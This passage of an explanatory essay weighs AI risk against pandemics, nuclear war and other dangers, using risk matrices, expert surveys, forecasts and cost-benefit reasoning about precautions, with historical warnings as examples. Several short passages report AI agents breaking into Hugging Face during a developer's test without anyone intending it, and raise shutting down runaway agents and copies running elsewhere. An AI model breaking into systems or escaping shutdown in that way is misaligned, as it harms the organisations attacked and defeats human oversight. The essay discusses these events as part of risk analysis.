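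The American risk analyst Tony Cox found in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or a higher rating to the smaller risk. Cox showed that when the rarer hazards are also more severe, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random.

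That last condition matters when ranking catastrophes, because events that kill a tenth of humanity are rarer than those that kill a thousand people. The UK's matrix avoids some of the problems. Its bands widen by a constant factor, which keeps large differences visible, and the 2023 edition drew lines around each point to show uncertainty. Still, two risks in the same square can differ fivefold in likelihood and fivefold in deaths, so one expected loss could be up to 25 times the other. There is no such limit in the top impact level or in the lowest likelihood band, where a 0.19% chance and a one-in-a-million chance both score 1.

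This does less harm when officials use the matrix to choose which emergencies to plan for, since they will plan for everything near the top anyway. But the matrix is a poor tool for deciding whether AI or an engineered pandemic is the greater danger. An assessor making that comparison needs the percentages and death tolls that went into the scores.

### Eighth, thirtieth and fifth

The World Economic Forum, which organises the annual meeting in Davos, ranks risks by how experts perceive them. Its *Global Risks Report 2026* (January 2026) draws on a survey of more than 1,300 experts. The table shows how five risks rank for 2026, over two years and over ten years.

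| Risk | 2026 | 2028 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 8th | 30th | 5th |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5th | 2nd | 4th |
| Geoeconomic confrontation | 1st | 1st | 19th |
| Extreme weather | 3rd | 4th | 1st |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 13th | 24th | 3rd |

The top row uses a different measure for 2026 than for 2028 and 2036, so it is very unlikely to show that people expect AI to be a serious problem this year, hardly any problem by 2028, and a serious one again by 2036. For 2026, each respondent chose the one risk they considered most important, and the ranking counts those choices. The rankings for 2028 and 2036 use severity scores. Only about 4% of respondents, some 50 people, chose AI for 2026, but that was enough for eighth place because the votes were spread over so many risks. A small group of very worried people can raise a risk's rank in a count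 of first choices without raising its average score much.

The jump from 30th to 5th is easier to interpret, since both ranks come from severity scores. AI was among the risks whose scores rose most between the two periods. The forum suggests that AI may rank low over two years because respondents regard the danger as distant, or because they think of it as part of something more immediate, such as war or misinformation. In the first case, respondents considered AI and decided it could wait. In the second, some of AI's risk is counted in the row below it, which ranks 2nd.

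The survey measures perception, so its ranks are not estimates of likelihood or harm. Infectious diseases ranked 27th among risks over the next two years, six years after a pandemic began and in the same year that British officials gave a new one at least a 5% chance within five years. Geoeconomic confrontation (the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar measures) rose eight places to first after a year of trade disputes. Respondents seem to be influenced at least partly by the news. The survey also came before the AI incidents of summer 2026, so the same people might well rank AI higher now. An assessor can use such a ranking to identify dangers that the public and officials are likely to neglect.

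### AI's share of catastrophic risk

Henry Willis and colleagues at RAND wrote the *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) for the US government to meet a requirement in a 2022 law. They examined six threats: asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid and severe climate change, and AI. They judged that the risk from the first two was roughly steady, while human activity was increasing the risk from the other four.

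The assessment did not give AI a probability. It described AI largely as something that makes the other threats worse and could also weaken the institutions and infrastructure societies depend on. This is defensible given the evidence, but it leaves the reader without a ranking. Knowing whether each of the six risks is growing doesn't tell you which is largest, because a growing risk can still be smaller than a steady one.

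The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel for the chance of a global catastrophe this century from any cause and from AI, then calculated AI's share of the total risk for each expert. The median share was 67% if AI progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

These percentages are shares of the total risk, and readers could easily mistake "67%" for the chance of a catastrophe. With rapid progress, the experts' medians were 10% for a catastrophe caused by AI and 15% for one from any cause, which leaves about 5% for everything else. With slow progress, AI's 2% risk and 30% share imply a total of nearly 7%, which again leaves about 5%. (This is approximate, because medians do not divide exactly.) The experts apparently think that other risks, such as war and disease, are about equally dangerous in both scenarios. AI's share more than doubles with rapid progress because its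 risk is five times as large.

The panel's members disagreed about what should count as AI risk. Those who gave AI a high share of the risk argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others considered nuclear war and pandemics substantial dangers in their own right. The disagreement is partly about definitions. If AI helps a laboratory make a virus that kills a billion people, one expert may attribute the deaths to AI and another to a pandemic, though both expect the same number of deaths. The panel's members are also experts on AI, so they may know less about the other dangers.

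The 2022 tournament is a useful check, because it had specialists in several fields and asked about each danger separately. These were the median probabilities by 2100:

| | Over 10% of humanity dies: superforecasters | Over 10% dies: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
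| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |

The superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons as the most likely cause of a catastrophe and AI as the most likely cause of extinction. Nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, but they thought it very unlikely to kill everyone, and RAND took the same view in its study of extinction. Whether AI or nuclear war is the greater risk therefore depends on whether the question is about catastrophe or extinction.

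The experts ranked AI first on both measures, but the figures for each risk come from specialists in it. AI experts supplied the 12% and nuclear experts the 8%. If people who study a danger tend to rate it highly, and AI researchers do so more than nuclear researchers, the ranking would partly reflect that tendency. The superforecasters' figures are the fairer comparison because the same people judged all three risks. But the superforecasters may have rated AI too low, since they turned out to have underestimated its progress.

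### Counting the same harm twice

The experts' disagreement over which risks to attribute to AI affects every ranking that lists AI beside the dangers it worsens. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists briefing for policymakers, gives cyber operations, manipulated information and the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as examples of these dangers. National assessments usually list each of them separately.

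Suppose a country faces four dangers (the figures are invented):

| Event | Expected loss a year | Part that AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | £10 billion | £2 billion |
| Cyber attack | £6 billion | £3 billion |
| Flood | £4 billion | None |
| Loss of control of an AI system | £1 billion | £1 billion |

The total is £21 billion. If the assessor ranks by event, AI appears only as loss of control and comes last. If the assessor ranks by cause, AI accounts for £6 billion and comes second, behind pandemics unrelated to AI (£8 billion). Both rankings are correct, but mixing them is an error. If the assessor lists AI at £6 billion beside pandemics at £10 billion and cyber attacks at £6 billion, the total rises to £26 billion because £5 billion of losses are counted twice.

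In Righetti's model of bioterrorism, AI added 12,000 expected deaths a year. An assessor can count these deaths under AI or under pandemics, but not both.

The British method ranks risks by event, which avoids double counting and suits emergency planners, since an ambulance service needs to know how many people will be ill, not whether AI was involved. But this method can hide AI's combined effect, because AI could add a little to twenty risks on the register without moving any of them into a higher band on the matrix. A government deciding what to do about AI itself needs a ranking by cause, so it makes sense to produce both rankings and label them clearly.

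### Unequal comparisons

A ranking can also go wrong if it defines one danger more broadly than another or assumes a worse scenario for it. The UK register splits flooding into coastal, river and surface-water floods, and each part looks less likely than flooding as a whole. If three independent kinds of accident each have a 2% chance, each scores 3 for likelihood, but the chance of at least one is about 5.9%, which scores 4. Listing "AI" on a single line next to three lines for flooding would therefore exaggerate AI's relative importance, while splitting AI into fraud, hacking, weapons and loss of control would understate it.

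People often compare the worst case for one risk with the typical case for another, such as extinction by AI with the next Covid-19, or an AI chatbot's mistakes with nuclear war. The choice of scenarios then determines the conclusion. Using a reasonable worst case for every risk is meant to prevent this, but it depends on officials excluding equally unlikely extremes for each risk. This is hard for AI because there is no history from which to judge what is extreme.

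Defining a global catastrophe as the death of 10% of humanity within five years can leave out dangers that do their harm slowly. Antimicrobial resistance kills almost 1.3 million people a year worldwide, according to the Cabinet Office. At that rate it would kill close to 100 million by the end of the century, but it would not count in a ranking of global catastrophes because it would never come near the threshold. The definition could also exclude much of the harm from climate change.

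Slow and sudden dangers can be compared by their expected deaths per year. A 1% chance that at least 800 million people die by 2030 is 8 million expected deaths, or about 1.8 million a year over four and a half years. With rapid progress, an AI catastrophe would therefore rank somewhat above antimicrobial resistance. With slow progress, the figure is about 140,000 a year, roughly a ninth of the deaths from resistance. This comparison doesn't account for how certain each number is. Doctors can count deaths from resistant infections, at least roughly, while the figure for AI is based on a survey.

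### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

A country can rank a risk correctly and still be unprepared for it. For years before 2020, British officials treated a pandemic as one of the gravest risks the country faced, but they had influenza in mind. In the 2017 register, the worst case for pandemic influenza was up to 750,000 deaths, while a separate entry for new infectious diseases suggested up to 100. Covid-19 was a new infectious disease, and it killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

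In its first report in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It criticised the risk assessment for relying too heavily on a single scenario and focusing on coping with a disease's effects at the expense of stopping its spread. It also found that officials had paid too little attention to how one risk can set off another.

The officials' reasoning was plausible. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) explains that they expected a plan for influenza to cover much of the response to any new airborne germ, because such a germ was likely to share features with influenza. The government now uses several different scenarios for some risks.

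Planners could make the same mistake with AI. The public guide to the 2026 register mentions AI mainly as something that makes cyber attacks faster and easier. Planners who work from that scenario will prepare for a criminal gang that wants money, with plans to trace its members, cut off payments and restore the victims' files. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had no demands, and the people running them had not intended the attack. In a larger incident of that kind, planners would need to know things that a ransomware plan doesn't cover, such as who has the authority to shut down the agents and whether copies are running elsewhere.

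Writing a scenario for each of these is better than choosing the most likely one. The government also prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of power or communications, so an error in the ranking does less harm. A hospital that can work for a week without its computers is better prepared for both a ransomware attack and a runaway AI agent. This doesn't help it against an engineered virus, which needs its own plan.

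## Weighing the cost of preparing too much against preparing too little

A plan for stopping a runaway AI agent costs money even if no agent ever runs away. Governments and companies have to decide how much to prepare before they know which dangers are real, so they may prepare too much or too little.

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose (the figures are invented) that an AI danger would do £100 billion of damage if it is real, and that safeguards costing £2 billion would prevent half the damage.

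| | Danger is real | Danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **Prepare** | £52 billion (safeguards plus remaining damage) | £2 billion |
| **Don't prepare** | £100 billion | Nothing |

A government that prepares needlessly wastes £2 billion. One that fails to prepare for a real danger loses £48 billion more than it had to. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the expected cost of preparing is £2 billion + (p × £50 billion), and the expected cost of not preparing is p × £100 billion. Preparing is cheaper once p is above 4%. This follows the same rule as the 1% threshold for the £20 billion measure. A measure pays when:

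Probability × loss × share of the loss it prevents > cost

If p is 10%, the government should prepare, even though nine times out of ten the preparation will prove unnecessary. Past false alarms are therefore weak evidence that preparing was a mistake.

People argue mostly about the probability, but the share of the risk that a measure removes matters just as much. A measure that removes 5% of a risk has to cost a tenth as much as one that removes 50% to be equally worthwhile. Even if a measure passes the test, the same money might do more elsewhere. At 10%, the £2 billion prevents £5 billion of expected damage, but a flood barrier at the same price might prevent £8 billion.

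### Harm that nobody can undo

The rule treats the decision as now or never. Decision-makers can often wait and learn more first, and that matters most when one of the choices is irreversible.

Publishing a model's weights is such a choice. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run or alter the model. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall every copy afterwards. Websites can take the files down, which stops many casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy.

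Suppose a model would bring £1 billion of benefits a year for five years, but has a 10% chance of proving dangerous and doing £30 billion of damage. A year of testing would settle which it is. (These figures are also invented.)

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | £5 billion − (10% × £30 billion) = £2 billion |
| Test for a year, then publish only if safe | 90% × £4 billion = £3.6 billion |
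| Offer the model now as an online service and withdraw it if it proves dangerous | (90% × £5 billion) − (10% × £3 billion) = £4.2 billion |

The last row assumes that a dangerous model does a net £3 billion of harm before the company switches it off.

The benefits of publishing the model now exceed the expected harm, but this is the worst of the three options. Testing first is worth £1.6 billion more because the company can still decide not to publish. If the company can withdraw the model after release, releasing it immediately is better than testing first, because people get the benefits while the company learns from how they use it.

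Economists call the value of keeping a choice open *option value*. It is a reason to avoid irreversible steps, but some precautions also do irreversible harm. Patients can die while a medicine is delayed, and a monopoly that grew up under a licensing law may outlast the reason for the law. Waiting is worthless if it brings no evidence, or if the evidence comes too late to use. If a vaccine factory takes three years to build and a warning would come one year before an outbreak, a government that waits for the warning cannot have the factory ready in time.

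People who want to delay a release and people who want to delay regulation both say they want to know more first. Who has the better argument depends on whether the release or the regulation would be harder to reverse.

### The biological safeguards as an example

The rule can be applied to the biology experts' forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused epidemic was 0.3% as a baseline, 1.25% if AI helped half of all non-experts to make a virus, and 0.4% if AI gave that help but safeguards were also in place.

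Risk added by AI = 1.25% − 0.3% = 0.95 percentage points

Risk removed by the safeguards = 1.25% − 0.4% = 0.85 percentage points

Share of the added risk removed = 0.85 ÷ 0.95 = about 89%

Righetti valued the loss that AI would add at about $100 billion a year. On these figures, the safeguards would be worth up to $89 billion a year.

That calculation combines the 89% from the survey, which covered attackers of every kind, with the $100 billion from Righetti's model, which covered lone attackers and assumed much less help from AI. Nobody has shown that safeguards would remove the same share of the risk in both cases.

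The survey alone gives a rough check. If every epidemic killed only the survey's minimum of 100,000 people, removing 0.85 percentage points of risk would save an expected 850 lives a year, worth about $7 billion at Righetti's value per life. This is a lower bound, since real epidemics could be far worse, but it is a twelfth of the other figure.

Both figures also assume that AI already gives this much help. If there is only a one-in-four chance that it does, the figures fall to about $22 billion and $2 billion. So safeguards that cost $1 billion a year are worth having in all four cases. At $10 billion a year, they are worth having only if epidemics are as deadly as Righetti expects, and at $50 billion the assessor also has to be fairly sure that AI already gives this much help.

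The burden depends on which safeguards a government adopts. The package that the experts judged included better-protected models, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and a requirement that developers keep the weights of the most advanced models closed. Checking DNA orders costs sellers some money and takes laboratories some time. It would also hinder attackers who don't use AI, a benefit not counted in the 89%.

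Requiring closed weights is a much larger step, because it stops outside researchers from studying and adapting the best models. It would also be hard for one country to do alone. Bengio and colleagues estimated early in 2026 that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, and that Chinese developers had become particularly important suppliers of open models. If Britain or America banned open weights, it could lose their benefits while much of the risk remained. The 0.4% applies to the whole package, so a government that wants only the DNA checks can't use it to estimate their effect.

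### Benefits that come late or not at all

The biggest downside of preparing too much is probably losing the good that AI would otherwise have done. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a June and July 2026 survey of the institute's expert panel about AI's benefits. The last row of the table comes from an earlier survey of the same panel about catastrophes.

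| Median expert's forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |
| Chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |

The three diseases killed about 2.5 million people in 2023, and US life expectancy was 79. With rapid progress, the median expert also expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, against about 2% over the past two decades.

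Suppose a precaution delayed all the health benefits of AI in these forecasts by one year. In every year up to 2050, the world would save only as many lives as it would otherwise have saved the year before. The total loss would equal the number of lives that would otherwise have been saved in the final year, about 1.15 million from these three diseases. A global catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, so the delay would have to lower the chance of one by 1.15 ÷ 800, or about 0.14 percentage points, to save as many lives as were lost. That is about a thirty-fifth of the 5% risk.

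Three diseases are a small part of what AI might do for people. If all the benefits together were worth ten times as much, a one-year delay would have to remove 1.4 percentage points of risk, more than a quarter of the total, to be worthwhile. It might be worthwhile if researchers used the year to learn to test models properly, but not if they only waited.

Not all of the difference between the two columns is due to AI or to anything a regulator controls. Many forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would greatly reduce deaths from the three diseases in the near term, because people die of them mainly where health systems are weak and incomes are low. The panel also expected life satisfaction to rise only slightly, from 5.44 on a ten-point scale in 2025 to about 5.5 or 5.6 in 2040. A delay may therefore do less harm than the table suggests. A global catastrophe, however, would kill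 at least 800 million people.

People can take the risk seriously and still expect AI to do more good than harm. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how AI would affect the United States over the next 20 years. It found that 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected a positive effect, compared with 42% of the public.

Precautions can also concentrate control. If only a few companies can afford to meet a rule, they will run the models that everybody else depends on. Bengio and colleagues warn that when healthcare, finance and education rely on the same few models, one flaw can cause failures in all of them. An assessor should subtract this added risk from the loss the rule prevents, and for some rules the result could be negative.

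### Emergency measures

Preparing too little risks the harm itself and leads to rushed decisions. In 2020, Americans had few cheap ways to slow the spread of Covid-19, so they stayed at home. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones puts the lost economic activity at nearly 4% of GDP, in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He doesn't claim that this was the right amount. With better tests and masks bought in advance, people could probably have given up less.

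On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as an emergency measure. Two days earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had closed a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. The June order doesn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. With a rule agreed beforehand, developers and customers could have known what would trigger a suspension and how long it might last.

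Waiting to act until after an accident sometimes works well. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour, and regulators then introduced new automatic halts to trading. They could learn from the crash because it did little lasting damage, whereas an engineered pandemic would do much more.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" between preparing too much and preparing too little. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

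Some governments required extra checks for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers then found that they could improve a model by letting it do more computing while it answers a question. The rules don't count that computing, so they may now miss some of the models they were meant to cover.

A company that spends longer on testing can lose customers to a less careful rival, and much of the harm from AI falls on people who are neither the company's customers nor its shareholders. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect some AI risks to go without an adequate response even when the evidence is good.

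Governments can make this dilemma less severe by paying for evidence instead of waiting for it. Suppose the biological safeguards, including closed weights, cost $30 billion a year (an invented figure), and are worth $89 billion a year if AI gives novices substantial help and nothing if it doesn't. If the chance that it does is one in four, the safeguards' expected benefit is $22 billion a year, which is less than they cost, so a government should reject them. If the government could first run a perfect trial to find out whether AI gives that much help, it would adopt the safeguards only when they were needed, for an expected gain of 1/4 × ($89 billion − $30 billion), or nearly $15 billion a year. The laboratory trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million. It was far from perfect, but even a trial that changed the decision one time in a thousand would be worth several times that amount.

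The dilemma is also more serious for some measures than for others. It is a real difficulty for a ban that would be expensive and hard to reverse, but there is little reason to delay a requirement to report accidents, because the reports are the evidence we would be waiting for.

### How much spending economists can justify

Jones asks what share of its income a country should spend on reducing the risk of extinction from AI. He ignores future generations and starts from the value US agencies put on a life, about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

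In his model, the best level of spending satisfies:

Spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the value of a person's remaining years, about 180 times annual consumption. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the answer is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

In his main calculation, Jones is more optimistic about how much spending can reduce the risk. He assumes a 1% risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would bring the risk down to 0.67%. When Jones drew the uncertain inputs at random ten million times, the best level averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least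 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third.

That average is easy to misuse because it isn't necessarily the best budget for a real government. Each run of the model calculates the best spending as if its assumptions were known to be true. A government has to choose one budget without knowing which assumptions are true.

Whether a government should spend anything on reducing AI risk depends on how large it thinks the risk is. By Jones's approximation, a country should spend nothing if the risk is below about a third of 1% and his other main assumptions hold. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2050 at 0.03%, which implies spending nothing. The AI experts put it at 1.1%, which implies spending a large share of national income.

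Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a more modest recommendation by standard cost-benefit analysis. They consider a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They suppose that it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. By "global catastrophe" they mean at least 5 billion deaths, a far higher threshold than a tenth of humanity. The calculation runs:

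1. In such a catastrophe, each American has at least a 5/9 chance of dying, since the world has fewer than 9 billion people.
2. Lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves at least 181,500 of 330 million American lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The benefit comes up to ten years later, so they discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

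The benefit is about $1,960 per American, for a cost of $1,210. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the effect, which would make the case much stronger.

The weak point is the 0.1, which they defend with a thought experiment. It asks the reader to imagine 1,000 versions of the world that fit the evidence and to accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. That may be true, but nobody has measured it. A reduction of that size would remove about 5% of the risk they estimate for the decade. Under Jones's main assumptions, the same $400 billion would remove only about 0.5%. Both papers conclude that governments spend too little, but their estimates of how much risk the money would remove differ roughly tenfold.

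Shulman and Thornley's argument is only partly about AI. They allow up to $10 billion for AI safety research and governance, and most of the rest of their proposed spending is for pandemics. By their method, the $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by about one in 65,000. Someone could doubt most of the published risk estimates and still accept that. The next $10 billion might not do as much, because extra funding can't quickly increase the number of people who know how to do the research.

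Neither calculation covers slowing AI down. Jones assumes that somebody will develop it and asks only how much to spend on reducing the danger. But he cites a result by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman that it can be better to adopt a transformative technology later if the damage it does is irreversible.

### Tiny chances of vast harm

If the loss in the decision rule is large enough, even a tiny probability will justify almost any cost. Suppose that 10¹⁵ people could live in the future if humanity survives. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would then save 1,000 lives in expectation, worth $7 billion at $7 million per life. Nobody could tell whether a policy had achieved such a small reduction, so a lobbyist could claim it for any policy.

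Shulman and Thornley think governments should not base their policy on concern for future generations. Doing so could require them to cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, and voters would throw out any government that tried. If a government counts only the 330 million Americans alive now, averting a one-in-a-trillion chance that they all die is worth about $2,300. It would still have reason to act on large risks, but could ignore absurdly small ones.

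This is a sensible rule for public money, but it gives little weight to many people's view that ending human history would be worse than the deaths of everyone alive. People can hold that view without expecting 10¹⁵ future people. Shulman and Thornley partly accommodate it by letting governments fund extra protection, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild, to the extent that today's citizens are willing to pay for it.

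A decision can have a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe and a tiny chance of causing one. Slowing AI, for example, might have a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction and a similarly small chance of causing it, by delaying a vaccine needed to stop a pandemic from killing everyone. When the evidence can't show which chance is larger, neither is a reason to act.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) against the strong precautionary principle, which forbids any action that might do serious harm. Precautions can do harm too, so the principle forbids every choice, including doing nothing. In *Maximin* (2020), he considered the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. He thought it was generally a poor rule, but that it could be reasonable when the worst case is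 catastrophic and nobody can put a probability on it, unless removing the danger would be very costly or mean giving up very large gains.

The last condition is hard to apply to AI. Sunstein noted that a new technology can have a small or unknown chance of doing enormous good, which he treated as the mirror image of a worst case. AI may have both that chance and a worst case. His approach supports cheap protection against an AI-designed virus, even without an agreed probability. It helps much less in deciding whether to halt AI development, because halting could also have a terrible worst case.

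### If AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable for policy, also object to drastic precautions because they think AI is a "normal" technology, like electricity or the internet. It may transform society, but over decades, because people have to turn new methods into useful products and then reorganise their work around them. Factory owners waited nearly 40 years for the full benefits of electricity because they first had to rebuild their factories to suit it. On this view, institutions will have time to adapt, and the greatest dangers come from people who use AI to exploit, deceive or control others.

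Drastic measures could make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Restricting advanced AI to a few licensed companies might help to contain a superintelligence, but otherwise it would give those companies more power and leave everyone exposed to the same flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a compromise would work, because some measures that protect against one future increase the danger in the other. They recommend *resilience*, the ability of a society to take a shock and recover. Most of their suggestions, such as better public institutions, early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help whichever view is right. Others, such as encouraging open models, might make a superintelligence harder to control. They also want governments to stay ready to change course.

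In 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a developer's own test, before any customer had adopted them. This counts against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the risks will come mainly from the use of AI in society, which slow adoption limits. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not protect against a system that acts outside the setting its developers intended.

Resilience is also less proven than its supporters suggest. Bengio and colleagues found that resilience measures are unevenly developed and largely untested against AI. For example, plans for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are not. Resilience also can't help a society recover from extinction, only from disasters that leave enough people and institutions to rebuild.

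Open models are the hardest part of the proposal to defend. A government that is ready to change course can withdraw a subsidy or a licence, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded if it later concludes that open models are dangerous. Most open models are probably harmless and some help defenders, but publishing the most capable ones needs stronger evidence of safety than a reversible step would.

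Narayanan and Kapoor have a good reply to people who want to act on current estimates of AI risk. They compare the danger of AI takeover to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements ruled that out. The true risk from AI may likewise be zero, and research could help to show it. This is an argument for funding that research before imposing an expensive ban. But astronomers had years to study an asteroid that was not becoming more dangerous, while AI researchers have to study systems that developers keep making more capable.

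### Measures that suit any estimate

People who disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe can still agree on many measures to prepare for one. They can test a measure by estimating what it would be worth if no catastrophe ever happened.

| Measure | Worth if no AI catastrophe comes | Main cost | When it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on orders for synthetic DNA | Hinders attackers who don't use AI | Fees and delays for laboratories | Across the range |
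| Tested backups and emergency plans | Limits damage from crime and power cuts | Equipment and staff time | Across the range |
| Reporting of AI incidents and protection for whistleblowers | Reveals ordinary faults | Paperwork and some lost secrecy | Across the range |
| Research on testing and controlling AI | More reliable products | Up to $10 billion a decade in Shulman and Thornley's package | Nearly all the range |
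| Releasing the most capable models in stages | Finds faults before everyone relies on the model | Benefits arrive a little later | Most of the range |
| Ban on publishing the weights of advanced models | Little | Lost research and competition, more power for a few companies | High estimates, with agreement between countries |
| Halting development for a year or more | Little | Delayed medicines and growth | High estimates, if people use the time well |
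| Spending several per cent of GDP | Some | Less money for other dangers | High estimates, if the money works |

This ranking is a judgement, and a measure's details could move it up or down. A reporting rule would rank lower if it required excessive paperwork from small companies, and a ban on publishing model weights would rank higher if it covered only models with proven biological ability. The first three measures are still hard to argue against, because they address harms that already happen and a government can repeal them if they prove useless.

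Governments can still prepare for the last three without adopting them. Several AI companies have made *if-then commitments*, which set out in advance what they will do if a model reaches a certain level of capability. A government could likewise draft a law on closed weights now and bring it into force only if a new laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters said such a result would double the chance of an outbreak. Drafting the law costs very little, and a sceptic can support it while expecting that it will never take effect.

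The law has to be triggered early enough, and waiting for another trial might take too long. The last one took more than a year, and somebody might publish the weights of the model being tested before a second one finished. A quicker, cruder test would be a better trigger, even though it would sometimes bring the law into force unnecessarily.

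## Warning without overstating or understating

If preparing is worthwhile whenever a danger has more than a 4% chance of being real, as in the invented example of the £2 billion safeguards, most justified warnings will look mistaken afterwards. A fair judgement of a past warning therefore depends on what people knew when they acted.

### Three warnings that looked wrong afterwards

In February 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a new strain of influenza. The strain resembled the one then blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 675,000 Americans. Blood tests suggested that about 230 soldiers at the base had caught the new strain. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people received the vaccine between October and December, but the pandemic never came. The government halted the programme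 on 16 December because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that causes paralysis and is occasionally fatal. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case per 100,000 recipients, or about 400 in all.

Ordering the vaccine was reasonable, because manufacturers needed months to make it. Suppose, using invented figures, that there was a 2% chance of a pandemic that would kill 500,000 Americans, and that a vaccine would save half of them. Ordering it would then save 5,000 lives on average. Congress had set aside $135 million, or $27,000 per life.

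The weaker decision was the one made in March to give everybody the vaccine. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the government in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), criticised officials for deciding more than they had to and for making no plans to reconsider. By October, there had been no wider outbreak, even during the Southern Hemisphere's winter. Officials could have stored the vaccine until one occurred.

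Their answer was that influenza spreads faster than clinics can vaccinate. Waiting was therefore a real risk, which makes the October decision closer than it looks in hindsight. Officials did not yet know about the syndrome, but vaccinating 200 million people would have caused about 2,000 cases and, if one in 20 was fatal, 100 deaths. If starting late would have led to 100,000 more deaths in a pandemic, vaccinating early saved lives on balance only if the chance of a pandemic was above 0.1%. Officials had justified the programme by citing a "strong possibility" without giving odds, so they had no figure to revise as months passed without a pandemic.

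The year 2000 computer problem is harder to judge because people acted on the warning before the date arrived. Many older programs stored the year as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300–600 billion on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. The result would have been the same whether the repairs prevented serious failures or the danger had never been serious.

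There is evidence for both explanations. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch a program fail, so they knew the fault was real in the systems they tested. A few faults also got through, including one that made a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculate the ages of pregnant women, more than 150 of whom received the wrong risk assessment for Down's syndrome. But the economist John Quiggin pointed out in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that countries and small businesses that had done little to prepare also had few serious problems. Some of them may have benefited from software that others had repaired, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests a good deal of the money was wasted.

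Repairing the systems behind banks, power supplies and hospitals was a good decision, because a failure there could have done serious harm before anyone fixed it. Replacing a small shop's computers in advance was often a bad decision, because the damage would have been minor and easy to undo, and the owner could have waited to see what broke.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version, concerned that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. It released larger versions in stages, and the full model in November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

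OpenAI's decision to delay publishing the model was a reasonable precaution, although it turned out not to be needed for that model. OpenAI could not have recalled the model once it was published, and waiting did little harm because the company could still publish it later. The delay also gave outside researchers time to test how convincing readers found the text. But the protection was limited, since two graduates of Brown University announced in August that they had trained a similar model with about $50,000 worth of computing.

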